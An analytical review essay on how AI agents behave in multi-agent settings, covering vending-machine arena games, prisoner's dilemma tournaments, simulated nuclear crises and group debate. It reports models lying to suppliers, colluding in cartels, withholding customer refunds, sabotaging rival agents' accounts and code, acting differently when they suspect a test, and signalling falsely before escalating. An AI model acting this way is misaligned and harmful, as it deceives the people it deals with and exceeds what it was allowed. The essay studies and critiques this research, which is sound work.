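### Did misconduct pay?

Lying often saved the models money in individual deals. Opus 5.5's invented quote reduced the price of a soda by about a quarter. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier it was a loyal, exclusive customer, though it had been ordering from others. Ignoring customers also saved money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 across six arena games.

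Yet the models that behaved worst did not usually win. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7, Fable 5 came last in the games where it started every cartel, and GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as Opus 5 while breaking far fewer agreements. In the single-player test, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, $15,515, without ever lying.

That isn't enough to show that honesty increases earnings, because the honest models may simply have been better at running a business. Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving suppliers and earned less than Opus 4.7, which talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that difference may come from the quotes Opus 4.7 invented. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, and neither mistake is related to honesty. A fairer test would run one model many times, with an instruction not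 to deceive anyone in half of the runs.

I also doubt that the cartels raised profits much. In July, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together earned 69% of what they made when playing alone. In September, the three models that didn't collude earned 78%. If the July cartels had kept prices high, I would expect the July figure to be the higher one, although the line-ups differed. Agreements that sellers keep breaking may not raise prices for long.

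### Few games, one goal and models that suspect a test

Where the number of games is known, each line-up played only four to six. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games in September, but if all three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four a third of the time. Its average lead of more than $2,400 is better evidence than its number of wins. The $400 gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in July is much weaker evidence, because Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $1,300 and $2,100 for the same two models' single-player averages.

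The prompt may also encourage misconduct. In the single-player version, it tells the model that only its bank balance counts. The arena prompt that Andon Labs quotes from the Mythos Preview games adds that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". A company that wanted its agent to obey the law would presumably say so in the prompt. Still, the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same kind of goal behaved very differently. Real companies will also give their agents profit targets, and may not think to forbid every form of misconduct.

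Test awareness is harder to deal with because it can either exaggerate or hide misconduct. Fable 5 reasoned that it could avoid paying customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If it would treat real customers better, the simulation exaggerates its misconduct. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules", but it might be more willing to collude where it expected no penalty.

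A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort its business decisions. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 ran a vending machine in the single-player test. The model remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up and took customer complaints for test questions. It haggled weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures, but its result may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

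This matters in the dispute over Opus 5. Anthropic reported in its release material that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and Andon Labs published the July results five days later. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real operations, as people can tell a video game from life. That seems a good reason to take the misconduct seriously, but it doesn't justify using how often it occurs in the arena to estimate how often it would occur in real markets.

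### When every agent is a Claude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a comparison with groups from a single developer. Between three and eight Claude agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by round 3. When they couldn't communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but competitors in a price war may also match each other exactly, so the price level is better evidence than the match. The article doesn't name the Claude version, which matters because Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differed so much.

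Similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays, the Claude agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time. In the June arena games, one model proposed cartels, another accepted and a third refused. Identical agents are less likely to split like this, so they may all join a cartel or all leave one together.

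An agent also has to decide which of its rivals' emails to believe. Anthropic tested this skill by giving a Claude agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A second test required agents to trust each other. Groups of four had to choose between two options, and only some members knew the decisive facts. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Making agents more suspicious in general would improve results on the first test but worsen them on the second.

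The most hostile behaviour came from agents that had no instruction to compete. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs and disguised their code as another agent's work. Anthropic based this set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the hostility is harder to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

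Each model went through 120 of these conflicts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them, while most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to choose a programming language by a performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the work their users had asked for.

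## Escalation in repeated games and simulated nuclear crises

A seller who breaks a price agreement, as several did in the vending-machine games, gains immediately but loses later if the others retaliate. The repeated prisoner's dilemma reduces this problem to two players with two moves each. Researchers have used it to compare how models from different developers retaliate and forgive. One of those researchers later studied the same behaviour in simulated nuclear crises.

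### Why the chance of another round matters

In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. In a single round, a player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

In a repeated game, the other player can respond. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone betrays it and then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger. If the match ends after each round with probability p, it lasts 1/p rounds on average, and the expected scores are:

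- Always cooperating: 3/p
- Always defecting: 5 + (1/p − 1)

If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperation earns 30 on average and defection earns 14. At 25%, cooperation earns 12 and defection 8. At 50%, they earn the same. At 75%, defection earns more, 5.3 compared with 4, because the match will probably end before the opponent can retaliate.

Under the grim trigger strategy, a player never cooperates again after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat, another classic strategy, copies the opponent's last move, so it returns to cooperation once the opponent does. A more generous version sometimes cooperates even after a defection, which can stop two retaliating players from punishing each other endlessly. Two rates therefore describe much of a model's play: how often it cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, and how often it does so after the opponent has defected.

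### Tournaments between developers' models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Most tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each of five phases, every player played every other player. High scorers then got more copies in the next phase, while the weakest died out. The models' prompt included the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and all recent moves.

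The table shows how often the more advanced pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The models differed little in long matches. When matches were very short, Gemini switched to defection, the better choice according to the calculation above, and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end and still argued that cooperating could build trust.

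Gemini, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call "strategically ruthless", was mainly unforgiving in the longer matches. Each model cooperated again at least 98% of the time after mutual cooperation. But in the 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated again only 3% of the time after being betrayed, compared with 16% for GPT-4o mini.

The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the classic strategies. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating after 63% of betrayals, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time overall. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated because it recognised that its opponents could reciprocate. A simpler explanation is that Gemini met fewer players who defected first, since all three models almost always answered cooperation with cooperation. The researchers ran each tournament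 only once, so small differences in who survived mean little.

### Newer models reverse the pattern

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in the prisoner's dilemma and many other games. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who chose a developer based on the 2025 tournaments could therefore have got the opposite of the behavior they expected.

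Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, which is hard to reconcile with such large changes within two developers' model ranges. Anthropic's models looked more consistent, but its four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with capability. However, the larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination, while the Haiku models also played against other language models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents.

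In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), models wrote whole strategies instead of choosing single moves. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed until one type had taken over, but never against strategies written by another developer's model. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports large differences between developers, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose aggressive strategies won up to 77% of the time. But that figure comes from a population that started with two thirds aggressive players, and in the same condition aggressive strategies won 64% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% with GPT-5.4 Mini.

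Players in Affonso's games also knew that round ten would be the last, unlike players in the 2025 tournaments, so a betrayal in that round could not be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. A model can therefore look cooperative for most of a game and abruptly stop cooperating once retaliation is impossible.

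### A nuclear crisis, turn by turn

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against its own copy, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

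A turn works as follows:

1. **Assessment.** Each model judges the situation, whether its rival keeps its word, and how good its own judgment is.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action and says how confident it is.
3. **Signal and action.** It declares what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will do. The two need not match.
4. **Outcome.** The game reveals both actions at once. The side with the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins outright.

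Each model sees its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. Major betrayals stay in its memory for longer and gradually fade. Neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted, so a threat can only influence later turns.

The actions come from a ladder of 30 options adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's 1960s work. The models receive descriptions of the options but not their values.

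| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, deployment, a demonstration explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one on a military target to a wider campaign |
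| 850 and 950 | Threats of strategic attack, including against cities |
| 1000 | Full strategic nuclear war |

Any choice of 125 or more also has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moves the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that made the choice knows the increase was accidental.

### What the 95% figure counts

Reports of the study differ on whether the models signalled, threatened or used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne gives this figure for two results. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and at least one side reached a value of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, also in 95%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives both figures, and its opening sentence describes the result as threats of nuclear strikes.

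Of the 21 games, 95% is 20, which leaves one without tactical nuclear use. That must be the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns and never went above 125.

The second figure probably overstates how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because it covers every value from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950. In one game, Claude chose the threat at 850 to put pressure on its rival while "staying below actual nuclear use". The figure also includes accidents, which can turn the threat at 350 into a strike by raising it a single step.

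The next table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of its 14 appearances. A game against its own copy counts as two appearances.

| | Signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

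Full strategic war occurred three times, always in deadline games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it in one of them, on turn 4 of a scenario in which the side that struck first was likely to survive. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1000, the level of full strategic war. Because the last column includes these accidents, it makes GPT-5.2 look the most willing to start an all-out war, even though it never chose one.

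### What changed under a deadline

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, with victory going to whoever held more territory. These are the wins and losses, leaving out games between copies:

| | Open-ended | Deadline | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

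GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones. Its highest move was 175 in a typical open-ended game and 900 in a typical deadline game. It reached 450 or more in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's moves hardly changed. Claude won every open-ended game but lost most of the deadline games, largely because of GPT-5.2's greater escalation.

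GPT-5.2's explanations resemble the reasoning for defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. In a race for mineral deposits, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and wrote that it would have no later chance to recover. It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted that it would keep fighting with conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes.

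GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline, but this is weaker evidence of a deadline effect than the change in its moves. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player overall, and five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest. The difference in opponents can't explain the whole jump, since Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. But if two equal players each won three of those six games, chance alone would divide their wins this cleanly between the two formats one time in ten.

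No scenario was run both with and without a deadline, and the scenarios also differed in other ways. In two of the four with deadlines, the country's survival was at stake. The models were told in one that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The mineral race helps a little here, because losing it did not threaten the country's survival and GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would give a much clearer answer.

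### Signalling one thing and doing another

Payne counts a signal as honest if the action falls within 50 points of it. By this measure, GPT-5.2 matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. When Claude departed from its signals, it usually did something more severe than it had signaled, while GPT-5.2 more often did something milder.

According to Payne, Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action's value was below 200, but exceeded them 70% of the time between 200 and 500 and 60% of the time above 500. Part of this pattern comes from grouping the moves by the severity of the action. An action of 850 is more severe than nearly every possible signal, while an action of 10 can't be much more severe than any signal except a concession. Severe actions would therefore tend to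 exceed their signals even if a model picked its signals at random. Grouping the moves by signal would be a fairer test. Some individual gaps are still striking, such as when Claude signalled 175 and chose 850.

Payne also describes GPT-5.2's late nuclear campaign against Gemini as exploiting a reputation for restraint. One turn before the attack, GPT-5.2 had signalled 350 but chosen only 80. On the turn of the attack, it signalled 725 and chose 725, and an accident made the result worse. Although this signal was honest, the attack took Gemini by surprise because Gemini had predicted restraint from GPT-5.2's past behaviour and the rules hid the signal until it was too late.

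The models' silence about accidents may have done more harm than false signals. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and although the prompts suggested that models consider telling the other side, none ever did so explicitly. Rivals then treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### The models, the pairing or the rules

The rules reward escalation because the player who takes the more severe action gains territory. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was close to losing on turn 5. On turn 7, it chose an action with a severity of 850 against the other's 350 and won. The rules also count a threat against cities as only 350 until a player has reached 450 with a nuclear strike, which gives players a reason to strike first. Nuclear exchanges weaken both armies, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins.

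No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". But a model that concedes loses territory whenever its rival takes a more severe action, and most of the scenarios included a warning that backing down would be disastrous. The result would be more alarming in a game where compromise could leave both sides better off.

Payne also concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than they make a rival back down. Rivals chose a milder action on the next turn after 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats. The remaining 73% includes rivals who carried on as before, so it doesn't show how many escalated. It would also help to know how often rivals backed down when nobody had threatened them.

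The rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently under them. The best comparison is a scenario in which allies are watching for signs of weakness. The 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached 850. The game between Claude and GPT-5.2 reached 575, though GPT-5.2 itself never went above 250 in that scenario. Two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at 125 or below for 40 turns. This is roughly what we would expect if each model had its own level of aggression regardless of its opponent. However, there was only one game per pairing, and the three games between copies of the same model used different scenarios, so those three can't be compared with each other.

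The results are also weak evidence about the developers, because GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship, while Gemini 3 Flash belonged to a cheaper tier and Claude Sonnet 4 was a mid-tier model from May 2025. Payne sees striking parallels with the personalities in the 2025 tournaments, but the differences seem at least as important. Claude was the most forgiving player in the tournaments but the most consistently aggressive in the nuclear games. In the tournaments, Gemini reacted most to a short time horizon and OpenAI's model ignored it, whereas in the nuclear games only GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to a deadline.

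*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what models recommend without an opponent or a score. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer Claude and Gemini models than those Payne tested. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

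A model has many chances to use a weapon during a game, so its rate of use should be higher per game than per decision. A model with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. But his models reached 450 in 64% to 86% of their appearances. Some of those cases were threats, but even allowing for them, something about playing the game probably made the models more aggressive.

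Jensen and colleagues also found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 percentage points. This supports the idea that some of its change under deadlines came from the wording of the scenarios, though the effect was small. The rate varied more with the country a model advised, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States across all eight models. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, so one or two games per scenario are a weak basis for describing a model's character.

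Leo Keay, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that the King's College games offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes Keay's own simulations of specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, which draw on military doctrine and exercises with people. Nuclear use in these simulations was usually limited and tended to begin when a side was about to lose the conventional war. GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons in Payne's study when it was about to lose. Keay's more realistic scenarios address one weakness of that study, but the article gives no rates to compare with Payne's.

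Payne thinks the games can help researchers explore crises, provided that the researchers first learn where models reason like people and where they don't. He doesn't present the games as a forecast of what a government's AI would do. He attributes GPT-5.2's behaviour to training on human ratings, which he thinks taught it to avoid harm and set a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. That would explain its restraint in open-ended games, and would fit the way it limited its strikes to military targets and stopped short of all-out war even when it was losing. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

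If he is right, a safety test without a deadline could miss behaviour that appears when a model is running out of time. All three developers have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them, because cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma changed substantially between versions.

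## Who gives way when models discuss a question

A model in a group discussion loses nothing by changing its answer, and the group may benefit, whereas a model that backed down in Payne's nuclear games lost territory. Each model first answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. The group votes after a few rounds or stops once all the models agree. Papers often call this multi-agent debate, but no model has a side to defend and, unlike in judged debate, no third party picks a winner. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) show each model the others' answers next to its own latest one and tell it to use the others' answers as "additional advice".

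Suppose two models answer B to a multiple-choice question and a third answers C. After one round of discussion, all three answer B. The third model may have followed the majority, or the others' reasoning may have revealed a mistake. It may also have switched only because someone asked it again.

### Changing an answer without seeing another

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time. In the first it only reconsidered, in the second it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

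The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the other answers and 51% when they saw the reasoning too. More than half of the changes made after seeing only the other answers came from copies that had also changed when reconsidering alone. To isolate deference, Hao and colleagues looked only at copies that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Of these, 29% adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. This figure may still be a little too high, because a copy that keeps its answer once might change it on a second try.

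Of the 960 answers that copies adopted by deferring to others, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers then told the copies most likely to follow others to think independently. Those copies adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

This control matters even more when comparing developers. When asked again without seeing any other answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Someone who put the two in a discussion and only counted changes would probably conclude that Qwen deferred to DeepSeek, when Qwen may have changed its answers just because it was asked twice.

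### Tone changes what models say more than what they choose

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared three groups of models on 50 survey questions with no right answer, all about political and social issues. One group had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Another had three different OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. The third had models from different developers, Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

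Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction (seek common ground), a hostile one (test each position and don't agree without a good reason) or neither. It then wrote its reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its choice on the survey question. The table shows the results when members of each group talked in pairs.

| | Strong agreement, friendly tone | Strong agreement, hostile tone | Mild disagreement, hostile tone | Turns in which a model changed its choice |
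|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Terra | 92% | 17% | 12% | 4.1% |
| Luna, Terra and Sol | 81% | 19% | 23% | 5.2% |
| Terra, Qwen and Inkling | 71% | 10% | 44% | 4.8% |

The large effect of tone on stated agreement is not surprising, since the hostile instruction told models not to agree too readily. Mixing also affected what the models said. Under hostile instructions, copies of Terra mostly qualified their agreement, while members of the mixed group disagreed more than three times as often as those copies did.

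Models in every group rarely changed their choices, still holding their original one at the end of a discussion in 92% to 97% of cases, including in discussions among three members. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra, which had been instructed to be hostile, attacked two of Inkling's reasons. Inkling accepted both corrections but kept its answer.

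As in that exchange, the models often had little to disagree about. Even without a tone instruction, two thirds of the replies in mixed pairs expressed strong agreement, and a model that already agrees with its partner has no reason to switch. But opposition made little difference. When Qian secretly instructed one member of a mixed pair to argue against its partner's conclusion, the partner changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without that instruction.

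Some models agreed less with their own reasoning after a partner pushed back. Qwen usually went from completely agreeing with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it. Inkling's rating of its own statement rarely changed.

Inkling was also the least likely to end with a different choice in the mixed pairs, doing so in 3% of cases, compared with about 7% for both Terra and Qwen. When paired with OpenAI's other models, Terra gave way in 12% of cases, about twice as often as Luna or Sol did. These differences are uncertain because there were only 50 questions, but there is no sign that models give way more readily to a model from another developer.

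Qian suspects that the models rarely changed their positions because they all had the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so a partner seldom had anything new to offer. If so, giving the models different documents or tools would change their positions more often than choosing models from different developers. No model in this experiment had private information, so that remains to be tested.

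### GPT, Claude and Gemini in 2025

An earlier experiment found much larger differences between developers' models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each debate, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and repeated this until they agreed or reached four rounds.

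The researchers report changed verdicts as a share of all 1,000 disputes, but in more than half of those disputes the two models agreed immediately and had nothing to discuss. The next table gives the changes as a share of the disputes on which the models initially disagreed.

| Pair | Disputes with initial disagreement | How often each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 339 | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
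| Claude and Gemini | 470 | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |
| GPT and Gemini | 464 | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |

How often a model changed its verdict depended far more on the model itself than on the one it faced. The experiment had no condition in which models reconsidered alone, so we can't tell how many of Claude's and Gemini's changes were deference. GPT-4.1's firmness is clearer, since it changed its verdict in only six of its 464 disagreements with Gemini.

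That firmness depended on which model spoke first. In another version, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. The two agreed at once in 66% of disputes when they answered separately, in nearly 90% when Claude went first, and in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed Claude, but Claude did not follow GPT-4.1 and may even have moved away from it.

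Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that seeing one other model choose a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by about 9. That would raise a 20% chance of choosing the verdict to about 70%. The multiplier was about 5 for Gemini and 1, or no effect, for Claude. GPT-4.1 followed other models readily before it had given a verdict, but rarely changed its verdict afterward.

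Qian found that newer models similarly stick to answers they have stated. Qwen3.8 gave its chosen option a probability of 46% when the prompt contained only the survey question, and 93% when the conversation also included its own answer. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. A group's organiser can therefore influence which model gives way by deciding which has to state its answer first.

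Models that readily change their verdicts don't always reach agreement. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model in the moral disputes, yet its discussions failed to reach agreement about twice as often as those of the larger 70B version. When the researchers told models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often.

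All of these models are now old, and the researchers ran each discussion only once. In Qian's mixed pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its choice about as often as Qwen3.8, so GPT-4.1's unusual firmness is probably no guide to how OpenAI's current models behave.

### What makes a message persuasive

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) broke messages into their elements to see which ones change a model's answer. They tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, each in groups of three copies. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and safety.

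Reasoning influenced Qwen more than a bare answer did. Seeing only the answer from another copy of Qwen multiplied the odds that it would choose that answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing the other copy's reasoning with the final answer removed multiplied those odds by about 3.7.

A false argument can still persuade a model. Hao and colleagues showed three models the same wrong answers with different kinds of support. GPT-4o adopted them 65% of the time when the message merely asserted that the answer was correct and 87% of the time when it gave a plausible but false argument. The rate rose from 24% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 38% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The effect of adding generic text that didn't address the question varied by model. It raised GPT-4o's rate from 65% to 78% but lowered DeepSeek's from 24% to 12%.

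These figures probably overstate how much more easily GPT-4o is misled than the other models, because the researchers took the cases from questions on which it seemed to have been misled before. In a separate test of over 14,000 cases in which three of four peers supported a wrong answer, Qwen3-Plus gave up its correct answer only 2 percentage points less often than GPT-4o.

A model may decide to change its answer before it explains why. Batra and colleagues stopped models just after they had read the other answers and made them choose immediately. In cases where Qwen went on to change its answer, it already chose the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it had reconsidered alone. The other two models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker for Llama.

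### Knowing whose answer it is

How the other speaker is described also affects how readily a model gives way. Batra and colleagues described a message's writer as a professor or a member of the public, and as having a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The track record had more influence than the title in all three models. For Llama, the title made almost no difference, while for Gemma it roughly doubled the odds of adopting the message's answer. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a writer with no description. Labels like these could help a group give more weight to its most reliable member, but a false label would have just as much influence as a true one.

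The simplest label tells a model whether an answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied pairs of copies that had given different answers. They subtracted how often a copy kept its own answer from how often it switched to the other's. This difference has two sources:

difference = (belief in the other's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on the other's label − weight on own label)

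Between identical copies of a model, the part of the difference due to beliefs should average out to zero, because neither copy's answer is better in general. Any remaining difference must come from the labels. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the difference on a general knowledge test was 61 percentage points in favour of the other copy. When the researchers removed the labels, it fell to 2 points. Most of the tested models favoured the other copy's answer, though Mistral-7B favoured its own on school mathematics problems.

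Batra and colleagues found the opposite preference, with models favoring answers labeled as their own. They swapped the labels on two texts and left the wording unchanged, so that a model saw another copy's answer as its own earlier one. This multiplied the odds of choosing that answer by 2 to 4, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect, so the order of the answers doesn't explain the preference.

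The two results are hard to reconcile. The studies used mostly different models and prompts, and they measured different things. Choi and colleagues counted the answers models gave after a full reply, whereas Batra and colleagues measured the models' leanings before they had written anything. A model could lean towards its own answer at first and then switch to the other while writing its reply. Running both measurements on the same model would show whether that happens. Until then, removing the labels is a simple precaution that works against a bias in either direction.

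Neither experiment tested labels that name a developer, so neither can show whether a Claude model would trust an answer more if it knew another Claude had written it. In Qian's comparison, copies of Terra expressed more agreement with each other than the mixed group did, but they may have had more similar opinions rather than more trust in each other.

### Why voting may do most of the work

Discussion can change many answers without making a group right more often. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an agent learns from others. Each agent keeps a running count of support for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the count. When it reads the group's answers, it adds each one to the count:

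new belief = (earlier support for the right answer + right answers just read) / (all earlier support + all answers just read)

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads five answers, including its own, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds them to its counts. On average, three of the five are right, and the new belief is 6/10, still 60%. If all five are right, the belief rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. Discussion can therefore move the belief up or down, but the expected belief doesn't change. A process with this property is called a martingale.

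If five agents answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if the agents first talk until they all agree, then under these assumptions their shared answer is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent's, because five identical votes carry no more information than one.

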